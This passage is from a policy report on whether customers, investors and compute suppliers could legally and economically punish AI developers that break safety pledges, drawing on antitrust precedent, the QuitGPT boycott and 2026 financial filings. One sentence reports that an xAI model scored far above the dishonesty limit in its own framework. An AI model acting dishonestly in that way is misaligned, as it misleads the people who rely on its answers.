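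The Guild's 176 manufacturers sold more than 60% of women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more, so most shops had to stock some of their dresses. Members registered their designs and refused to supply any shop that sold copies. The Guild sent "shoppers" into stores to look for copies. A Guild tribunal decided disputes over whether a dress was a copy, and a second tribunal heard appeals. The Guild sent its members red cards naming uncooperative shops and white cards naming cooperative ones. It audited members' books and fined rule-breakers heavily, in one case $1,500. Textile makers allied with the Guild would sell cloth only to dressmakers who had agreed to supply only cooperating shops. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them because of threats to cut off their supply.

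The Guild would have done well on most of the five tests from the Maghribi case. It had plenty of leverage, and its tribunals and cards gave members shared knowledge of each breach. Members had a private interest in punishing copying because copies took their sales, and fines and audits kept them together. The Guild would have done less well on the test of aim, because it also had rules that had little to do with copying. It regulated members' discounts and the days of special sales, and forbade members to supply people who traded from home.

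The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered the Guild to stop, and the justices upheld the order. They objected to much of what had made the Guild effective, including its power over the market, its coercion of shops and its inspection of members' affairs. They also objected to its tribunals, which they said made the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" that intruded on the powers of Congress.

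The Guild wanted to prove that its boycott was reasonable and protected workers and consumers as well as manufacturers, but the justices held that this evidence was irrelevant. They added that the dressmakers could not have combined in this way to suppress copying even if copying had been unlawful in every state. Proof that an AI developer broke a pledge, or even a law, would therefore not be enough to make a joint refusal to deal with it legal.

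The Guild's members, however, stood to profit if the copyists went out of business. A hospital that drops a model because the developer skipped a safety test does not profit in this way, so a court might view its reasons more favorably.

### Boycotts for a cause

In 1966 several hundred black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, voted to boycott white merchants until local leaders met their demands for racial equality. Watchers outside the shops noted who went in, and organisers read the names aloud at meetings and printed them in a newsletter. An organisation that bought food for a federally funded children's programme joined the boycott and told its local staff to buy only from black-owned shops. The merchants sued for their losses.

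The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) that the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly, covered the nonviolent parts of the boycott. The protection extended to publicly naming people who broke the boycott, even though this served much the same purpose as the Guild's red cards. The boycotters wanted political change and did not compete with the merchants. But the justices wrote that government may still stop businesses from joining together to suppress competition.

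*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) shows how narrow this protection is. About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., earned almost all their income by defending people who couldn't afford a lawyer, for at most $30 an hour. In September 1983 about 90% of them refused to take new cases until the city paid more. The criminal courts nearly collapsed, and within two weeks the city raised the rate to $35. The U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the poor now had better lawyers, but it still held the boycott illegal because the lawyers' immediate aim was to raise their own pay. The boycott's political message didn't make it legal, since every boycott conveys some message. The lawyers remained free to publicise their grievance and lobby the city.

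Members of the public who cancel their subscriptions over a broken safety pledge are in much the same legal position as the black residents who took part in the Mississippi boycott. Rival developers are in a weaker position than the Washington lawyers, since they would gain the punished developer's customers. The position of business customers is less clear. They would be acting for a cause and would probably be worse off with one fewer developer to choose from, but neither decision settles whether commercial firms can claim the protection that the Mississippi residents received. Their legal position would be weaker if they also asked the developer for a discount.

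Employees have more freedom than companies to act together. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Klor case that the Sherman Act applies to labour unions only to a very limited extent, because their objectives are not normally commercial. Unions may still be barred from organising secondary boycotts, which put pressure on a firm outside the dispute. People who run their own businesses don't have this freedom. The Washington lawyers behaved much like workers on strike, but the law treated them as competing sellers of a service. A developer's safety staff could therefore refuse work together with less antitrust risk than independent consultants who test its models for a fee.

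### Insurers

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives US insurers a narrow exemption from antitrust law. According to a legal opinion by GAO (2005), the audit office of Congress, the exemption covers only core insurance activities, such as setting rates and dealing with policyholders, and only where state law regulates them. It doesn't cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation.

"Boycott" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), Justice Scalia explained that insurers boycott a target when they refuse unrelated business with it to force terms on it in another transaction. Agreeing only on the terms of the transaction in question is not a boycott. Suppose several insurers agree not to cover a developer against harm caused by its models unless an outside auditor has checked its safeguards. They have agreed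 on terms, and may be exempt if state law regulates the arrangement. If they also refuse to insure the developer's offices until it gives in, they lose the exemption. This is true even though the developer is a customer and not a rival insurer, because the Court held in *St. Paul Fire & Marine v. Barry* (1978), a case brought by Rhode Island doctors, that the boycott exception protects policyholders too.

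### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It allows such an agreement if the companies prove that it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that the agreement does not eliminate competition. A good purpose therefore counts for more than it did in the Guild's case if the companies can show real benefits.

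Companies still can't enforce the law themselves by agreeing to stop dealing with a business. Three Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that competed with them, and argued that Akcenta had been operating in Slovakia without a licence. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that this made no difference, because enforcing the law was a job for public authorities.

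The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more favorable to common standards for sustainability. A standard is unlikely to raise competition concerns if all interested competitors can help write it, nobody has to adopt it, and those who do may go beyond it. Participants must also share only the sensitive information that the standard requires, and give others fair access to the finished standard. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants must together have no more than 20% of the market. Under the guidelines, competitors can generally also share a database of suppliers with good or bad practices, as long as nobody has to act on it. The guidelines define sustainability broadly, including human rights and animal welfare, but it is unclear whether a promise to test an AI model would count.

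### What legal threats did to recent coalitions

Coalitions can collapse without any judge ruling against them. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which large insurers formed with UN support in 2021, asked each member to set targets for cutting the greenhouse gas emissions of the businesses it insured. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members to question whether the alliance was legal, and many of the largest insurers left within weeks. The alliance dropped its requirement to set targets, but the UN still replaced it with a discussion forum in April 2024, before any court had decided whether the alliance broke the law.

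Advertisers won a lawsuit over an alleged boycott, but their coalition had already closed. The World Federation of Advertisers launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful content. In August 2024, Elon Musk's social network X sued the federation and several large advertisers, alleging that they had used GARM to withhold billions of dollars because they disliked how X moderated content. The federation closed GARM that month.

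Judge Jane Boyle in Dallas dismissed the lawsuit on 26 March 2026. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, quotes her as writing that X had complained only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". She concluded that antitrust law does not let a company sue over that kind of harm. X and the federation settled four months later. According to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026), the federation said it would not revive GARM or create anything similar.

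X is still pursuing other advertisers before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The US Justice Department has sided with X against ten of them, MediaPost reported in August in *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Yun (2026) argues in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* that members of a trade association directly harm a trading partner when they jointly press it for better terms, citing the Washington lawyers as an example. The American Antitrust Institute also criticises the judge's reasoning in *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*, but takes no position on whether the alleged boycott reduced competition. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others reply that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive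 X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

If Judge Boyle's reasoning stands, business customers who jointly leave an AI developer for its rivals will have a good defence if the developer sues them. That defence wouldn't work against the government, which doesn't have to show that it suffered this kind of harm.

The FTC has already acted on a similar theory. In June 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its competitor Interpublic on condition that Omnicom would not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Individual clients may still choose where their own advertisements appear. The order, which the FTC made final that September, binds only Omnicom, and no court has tested its reasoning because Omnicom consented to it. Still, it suggests that enforcers' opinion of a cause can affect which boycotts they pursue, and a hostile administration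 could easily see a coalition formed over AI safety as ideological.

### Safer ways to act

In Greif's account, each Maghribi merchant refused to hire a cheat because hiring him cost more, and needed no promise from the others to do the same. This part of the law might therefore have given them little trouble. Companies could do something similar if an independent auditor or a public authority published a finding that a developer had broken its pledge. Each customer could read the finding and decide alone whether to stop buying from the developer.

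Companies would have to be careful about discussing plans to stop dealing with a developer, because a court can infer an agreement from assurances followed by matching behaviour. But coalition members that will act only if others do need those assurances. A threshold pledge signed by several companies would be written evidence of an agreement. Separate contracts, in which each buyer reserves its own right to leave after a breach, would be less risky.

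A common safety standard is also fairly safe legally if it only describes good practice and leaves each firm to decide what to do about developers that fall short. Firms run into legal trouble when they also agree not to deal with those developers. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused its heater a seal of approval and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas for it. The U.S. Supreme Court later listed the case among the boycotts it condemns outright.

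The Supreme Court wrote in the stationers' case that fair procedure could not save a boycott that was illegal *per se*, and that the lack of it could not make a lawful expulsion illegal. Procedure matters more when a statute authorises an industry to police itself. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to an outside broker and wouldn't tell him why. The Court accepted that Congress wanted the exchange to discipline its market, but held that this did not entitle it to punish someone without notice or a hearing.

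A coalition would be safest if a law required its members to stop dealing with a developer, or clearly authorised them to. Vague permission might not be enough. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First-Quarter Update* (2026) describes a March 2026 decision in which the Fifth Circuit found that Texas had authorised utilities, but not cities, to act anticompetitively. California's and New York's laws on safety frameworks leave punishment to the state and don't authorise companies to boycott a violator.

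Companies may jointly lobby for a law against dealing with a developer, even if such a law would ruin the developer. They would take a much greater legal risk if they began the boycott first to press the legislature to act, as court-appointed defense lawyers in Washington, D.C., did to get higher fees.

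## Could business customers and the public withhold their custom?

Customers can punish a developer by cancelling subscriptions, moving their work to a rival's model, or using the developer's models less. A business that decides to do this on its own runs little legal risk. How much the developer loses depends on which customers leave, because some pay it far more than others.

### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

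Businesses now bring in most of the revenue at both companies. At the start of 2026, about 60% of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses had overtaken consumers (凤凰网, *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务*, 2026). She had expected the two to draw level only at the end of the year. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the business share at more than half (吕, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, 2026). OpenAI took in over $10 billion from July to September, and its annualized revenue reached about $50 billion. Its operating loss for the quarter was about $10.9 billion (GameBusiness.jp, *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引*, 2026).

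Anthropic depends on businesses even more. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, summarises the accounts the company filed this autumn to prepare for a stock market listing. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions. These figures only roughly separate businesses from consumers, because companies also buy subscriptions for their staff.

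Over the year to September, Anthropic got 74% of its revenue from about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000, and the rest from about 40 million smaller customers. The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. None supplied more than 10%, whereas in 2025 two unnamed customers supplied 12% each, according to McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

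These figures give a rough idea of customers' leverage. The 11,900 large customers spent an average of $2.2 million each. Anthropic would lose about 0.6% of its revenue if a hundred of them left, and about a quarter if the five largest did.

Most of these customers could leave quickly. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or quit with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years and give up the right to cancel. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about two months' worth at October's pace. It owed $69.8 billion for computing power and leases over the following year, and it must pay much of its computing bill whether or not customers use the capacity.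 A broad loss of business would therefore hurt Anthropic, but not immediately, because it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

### What it costs to leave

Consumers switch AI providers easily. An October 2026 study from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that only 20% to 45% of paying users are still with their first provider after a year (reported in Kitson 2026, *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*).

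The evidence is mixed on how readily businesses would switch developers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their software testing and releases that they wouldn't drop it for a better rival model. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months and that switching costs last longer. But Sacra notes that companies often pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them when a new release changes which model is best for a task. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the technology company Fireblocks, told Axios, in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space".

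How easily customers can switch developers may depend on how they use the models. A company that sends documents to a model for summarising can send them to another model next week, but one whose engineers have organised their work around one developer's tools has much more to redo. Companies that already pay two developers are probably the best placed to punish one of them, since they can move work without signing a new contract.

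### The QuitGPT boycott

The best-measured attempt by customers to punish a developer is QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott OpenAI's ChatGPT. It began early in 2026 as a protest about party politics. Public records had shown that Brockman and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting Donald Trump, and activists responded by collecting pledges to cancel. They had collected about 17,000 when TechRadar published *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. In early February, QuitGPT offered to stop once OpenAI's executives promised to end all donations to Trump, Republicans and their allied fund.

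The campaign grew much larger at the end of February. On the 27th, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and within hours OpenAI agreed to supply its own for classified military networks. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety, but it was protesting a military contract rather than a broken safety pledge.

QuitGPT's organisers first claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part in the boycott, and soon afterwards 2.5 million. Neither figure is a count of cancelled subscriptions. Farrant explained in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that the 1.5 million included anyone who had cancelled, shared a boycott message or signed up on the website. A QuitGPT footnote quoted by TechRounder describes the 2.5 million as an estimate from website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data". MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* treated the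 1.5 million as paid cancellations, but the other accounts contradict it.

Many participants had also joined before the contract existed. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a post in which the historian Rutger Bregman put the number of participants at over 700,000. Forum readers were replying to the post while Anthropic was still deciding how to answer the Pentagon.

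Even the larger claim is small next to ChatGPT's audience, which FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* put at more than 900 million people a week. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, a little over 1% of the revenue it was making by autumn, though a larger share of what it was making in March. Free users can't reduce subscription revenue by leaving. A reader of the forum post pointed out that OpenAI saves the cost of answering them when they leave, though investors might still worry about falling user numbers.

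Data on app use are more reliable than the campaign's count. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, published its figures in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. US downloads fell 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday.

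US downloads of Claude, Anthropic's rival app, rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and the app took first place in Apple's US app store. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time on 2 March. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that another firm, Appfigures, dated this to 28 February.

The change in ChatGPT's audience was smaller than these percentages suggest. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, and somebody who deletes an app can keep paying for the service or use it in a browser. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of that fall may have been the usual weekend dip. But US visits to its website on Sunday were down 17% from the week before, which is harder to attribute to the weekend. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on Monday. Its mobile audience was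 still 60 times as large as Claude's.

### How long it lasted, and what OpenAI did

TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had reached that mark by June, also by Sensor Tower's estimate. In the same month, its market share fell below half for the first time. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, linked this to the growing popularity of Google's Gemini. So ChatGPT kept growing, but its rivals grew faster. The boycott may have contributed to that, but Bregman was already writing about a steep fall in ChatGPT's market share before the military contract.

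Claude kept some of its gains. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes card payments by 28 million US consumers, which show that Claude's paying US customers increased by 75% between January and June. But new subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February, so most of that rise came before OpenAI signed its contract. eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes the growth to new products, viral marketing and Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon. The boycott probably led some paying customers to switch, but nobody has separated them from those who would have switched anyway.

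It is also hard to credit the boycott with changing anything at OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had built "technical safeguards" into the contract, but these were hardly a concession to the boycott, since FOX 4 reports that scepticism about them helped to fuel it. The campaign's demands had also shifted. In mid-February QuitGPT wanted to warn companies against helping ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, but two weeks later its main grievance was the military contract. If OpenAI had wanted to give in, it would have been unclear whether ending the boycott required dropping the contract, the donations or both.

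QuitGPT shows how quickly the public can act when everyone learns of the same event at once. Altman announced the contract himself, so nobody had to prove it existed. The dispute earlier that month over OpenAI's coding model depended on the meaning of one clause, and it did not lead to a comparable wave of cancellations.

The boycotters' choice of alternatives also suggests that safety pledges weren't their concern. QuitGPT recommended Claude and Gemini, among others. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause training four days before Claude reached the top of the app store, and Google had just faced its own accusation over Deep Think. Someone who left ChatGPT to defend safety pledges would have had good reason to doubt both Claude and Gemini.

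### A call to boycott the whole industry

In September the AI critic Gary Marcus proposed a much broader boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had written publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely but fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens or attacks on infrastructure. He argues that today's models are too unreliable for the power people give them, that the developers have no serious plan to fix this, and that the US government is too close to the industry to act. He would lift the boycott if the developers "get their house in order".

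If the call had any effect, it was too small to stop the industry's growth. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

Marcus asks much more of people than QuitGPT did. A ChatGPT user who joined QuitGPT could switch to another chatbot within minutes, but a person who boycotts all generative AI has to do without it. Alice Cecile, a programmer who shares many of the critics' fears, writes in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026) that people cannot boycott AI out of existence. A boycott of all developers is also a poor way to enforce pledges. A developer that kept its promises would lose as many customers as one that broke them, so the boycott would give no single developer a reason to keep its pledges.

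### Why businesses left or cut back in 2026

Businesses have restricted or dropped developers this year, mostly to protect their data, trade secrets or budgets. The largest dispute was over a policy Anthropic introduced in June of keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. A consultant quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". OpenAI used the dispute to court business customers, reminding them in August that it could serve them without retaining their data.

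OpenAI also previewed an option called Private Safety Processing, which stores some data under different arrangements. The name suggests that developers want to keep chats partly to check them for dangerous use. If so, customers were resisting a safety measure. Buyers with this much influence over a developer's terms could weaken its safeguards as well as defend them.

Companies also worry that developers will learn their business and then compete with them. In July the heads of Microsoft and Palantir warned companies that they risked losing their know-how this way, though both firms sell their own AI products. OpenAI and Anthropic say that they don't train models on business customers' data. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report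 that Sacra cites. Hale (2026) reported in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that the two companies have tried to reduce their employees' use of Claude so as to rely less on outside AI.

Price matters too, because a company that pays by usage can run up a large bill without noticing. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back from Claude Code for this reason. Palazzolo reported in *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* that big customers were renegotiating their annual contracts with developers late in the year, and that some were resisting the terms.

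No customer in these reports gives a broken safety pledge as a reason for leaving. The closest is Forlini's remark that recent incidents of "rogue AI" had made companies more afraid that a model would collect or publish their data without permission. These companies are reacting to a safety failure, but only to the part that could hurt them. Anthropic weakened its pause promise in February, which posed no such threat to customers, and its revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Some customers may have objected, but clearly not enough to slow that growth.

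### Why buyers seldom punish a risk to everyone

A customer can protect its own data by leaving a careless developer, whatever other customers do. But leaving doesn't protect it from a risk to the whole world. If the developer carries on, the customer has paid to switch and is in as much danger as before. The customer also benefits if others force the developer to change, even if it stayed.

Suppose a hospital would have to spend $200,000 to switch to another developer's model. It discovers that its current developer stores patient records badly, and it estimates a 5% chance of a leak that would cost it $10 million. The hospital switches because doing so avoids an expected loss of $500,000.

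Suppose instead that the records are secure but the developer has skipped a promised safety test, which adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, or $10,000 for the hospital if it is spread evenly over 100,000 organisations. If the hospital's departure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the developer run the test, the hospital's expected gain from leaving is $10. The expected gain for all the organisations together is $1 million, five times the cost of the move, but the hospital would have to pay that whole cost itself.

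The numbers are invented, but the hospital's decision doesn't depend much on them. Even if its departure were certain to change the developer's mind, the hospital would spend $200,000 to gain only $10,000. Businesses would have a selfish reason to leave if they thought that a developer careless about its public promises was also careless with its customers' data, just as a Maghribi merchant had a selfish reason to avoid a known cheat. That suspicion is reasonable, but a breach such as a late safety report is weak evidence that a developer mishandles data.

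Consumers sometimes act without such gain, as many of QuitGPT's supporters did. They gave up little by taking a stand and may have valued doing so for its own sake. But a hospital director who wants to do the same has to justify the $200,000 to a board.

### Does a choice of similar models help?

Leaving may cost far less than $200,000. Bregman argued that people can replace ChatGPT in ten seconds with something just as good. If businesses could do the same, a staff complaint or a little bad publicity might be enough to make them switch. This argument is good for companies that already use several models, but weaker for those PitchBook describes.

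But a developer can replace lost customers as easily as those customers can switch to another developer. More than half of paying consumers leave their first provider within a year anyway, so every developer is constantly recruiting its rivals' former users, most of whom won't know or care about a broken pledge. Growth makes lost customers even easier to replace. Between July and October, Anthropic added about $15 billion to its annualised revenue. At that pace, it could make up for the loss of a hundred large customers of average size in under a week, even if each now spends twice its average over the past year.

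A developer can also offer better terms to customers who are thinking of leaving, as Bruges did to Cologne. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and it still grew. Businesses that are already bargaining over price would find such offers tempting. Some might raise a safety complaint to get a discount and then drop the complaint.

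Customers also need a better alternative. Four leading developers are already backing away from promises to pause, so a buyer that cares about those promises might have to choose a less capable model, perhaps one it runs on its own equipment. Losing some quality would make switching harder.

Customers may push developers towards breaking pledges. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*. Some of the customers using those models would presumably have stayed with an older one if Anthropic had released nothing new. But a developer that held back a model for half a year to finish its safeguards would risk losing many customers to a rival that hadn't waited.

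The largest buyers are the most likely exception. Anthropic would struggle to replace five customers that supply a quarter of its revenue, and five companies could agree on what counts as a breach more easily than millions of subscribers could. But each would have far more work to move to another developer than a typical customer, and they would take on the legal risks of a group boycott if they agreed to leave together.

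## Could suppliers of computing power and capital cut a developer off?

OpenAI and Anthropic need vast numbers of specialised chips to train and run their models, and they get nearly all of them from other companies. A developer that loses customers can look for new ones, but it can't serve any without computing power, which few companies can supply on this scale. Suppliers therefore have far more leverage over these two developers than customers do. Several suppliers also own part of a developer or compete with it, which affects whether they would want to punish it and whether anyone should trust their reasons.

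### Who supplies, owns and competes with whom

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Some of these amounts are upper limits, so the two companies may spend less. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic puts its total purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, at $895.4 billion.

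More is known about Anthropic's contracts because, unlike OpenAI, it has published an S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum sums Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their computers.

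| Supplier | Largest known contracts with developers | Stake in a customer | Builds its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic, at least $110.0bn to 2036; OpenAI, about $138bn | Anthropic, and a stake in OpenAI | Yes |
| Google | Anthropic, at least $121.3bn to 2033 | Anthropic | Yes, Gemini |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, $250bn; Anthropic, at least $44.9bn to 2033 | Both | Yes |
| SpaceX | Anthropic, up to $120.5bn into 2029; Google, about $30bn to 2029 | None known | Yes, xAI's Grok |
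| Oracle | OpenAI, about $300bn | None known | No frontier model |
| Nvidia | Chips for most of the companies above | Both | Yes, openly released ones |

Google and xAI are harder to cut off because they have their own data centres. Google also designs its own chips, but xAI still depends on Nvidia for its chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. In principle TSMC could put pressure on every developer, but it sells to chip designers and has little control over who uses the chips.

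### The supplier that can leave without a reason

SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI this year, rents Anthropic a large part of its computing power. Either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, as both have confirmed in filings. Willison (2026) quotes the clause from the S-1 that SpaceX published in May, when the rent was $1.25 billion a month.

The companies have since enlarged the deal and pushed back the date when either can leave, according to a comparison of the two sets of filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). As of October, the rent was due to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX could therefore stop supplying the first block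 of computers in early April 2027 at the earliest, and the second at the end of May.

Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year at the full rate. That is more than its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, which Sean puts at roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly. In June, PitchBook estimated that leaving SpaceX in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, technical changes and slower service. The lease has more than doubled since then, so leaving would probably cost more now.

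Anthropic could afford to replace SpaceX's computing capacity, but finding the computers would be harder, because the shortage that makes this capacity valuable also limits what Anthropic could rent elsewhere. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, about half its total computing bill, and paid much more for it than for comparable capacity under long contracts. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic's spread of suppliers gives it "some cushion, but not unlimited cushion".

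SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue too, at least for a while. An unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg reported that this was Anthropic. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. It was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic enough to have to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to sound confident, but demand for computing was strong enough to make the claim believable.

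SpaceX therefore comes closest to having a private interest in punishing a developer, an interest that customers lack. If it gave Anthropic notice after a broken pledge, it would weaken a rival and could use the freed chips to train Grok. But it would have the same motive if Anthropic had kept every promise. xAI itself had released a model that scored far above the dishonesty limit in its own framework. Other suppliers would need an independent finding before they could take seriously an accusation by SpaceX that a rival had broken a safety pledge.

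SpaceX has a similar hold over Google. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a lease under which Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026. This lease also has a 90-day exit, available after this year ends. Nvidia has a milder conflict of interest. Morningstar's interviewer said it is reportedly developing open models to compete with Anthropic's. Rolfes replied that Nvidia can offer such models cheaply because its main goal is to sell more chips. If so, losing a big customer would probably cost Nvidia more than its own models would gain.

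### Suppliers that would lose twice

Amazon would lose sales and investment value if it cut Anthropic off. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon values its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. Amazon (2026) puts the annualised revenue of its whole cloud business at $184 billion.

If a cut-off reduced Anthropic's value by a fifth, Amazon's holding would shrink by almost $48 billion. That is more than four years of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, which average $11 billion a year. Amazon could bear losing the payments alone, since they equal about 1.5% of its revenue. Changes in Anthropic's value already affect Amazon's results. According to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), Amazon said its quarterly profit fell this autumn mainly because it did not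 repeat a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic from a year earlier.

Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. It held about 27% of the company after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Rolfes says it also receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Google competes directly with Anthropic, so it would gain some customers from a cut-off but lose money on its Anthropic shares.

A supplier that owns no shares in a developer may still depend on its payments. Akamai, a much smaller cloud company, expects Anthropic to pay it about $1.66 billion a year, equal to 39% of Akamai's revenue. AIStockWire lists about $300 billion of computing contracts for Oracle, all from OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could most easily manage without a developer's payments, but each owns part of a developer it supplies.

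Owning shares also gives a supplier a reason to care about safety. If a model caused a disaster, Amazon could lose much of its $238.7 billion stake, while a customer with no stake would only have to find another model. An owner might well press a developer in private to keep its promises, but it probably wouldn't cut the developer off, because that would cause some of the loss it wanted to avoid.

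### Money that depends on growth

Google and Amazon have already attached conditions to their funding of Anthropic, and the public ones reward growth. Google has offered up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, and can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps that depend on computing milestones. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out both offers. If Anthropic paused to finish its safeguards, it would risk missing these revenue and computing targets.

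Fixed computing bills add to this pressure. Kahn reported that Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its financial commitments. A developer that stops selling a dangerous model still owes the cloud companies their minimum payments.

Lenders could charge a developer a higher interest rate if an independent auditor found that it had broken a safety pledge. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the agreement, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A similar increase of four percentage points on $10 billion of debt would cost a developer $400 million a year.

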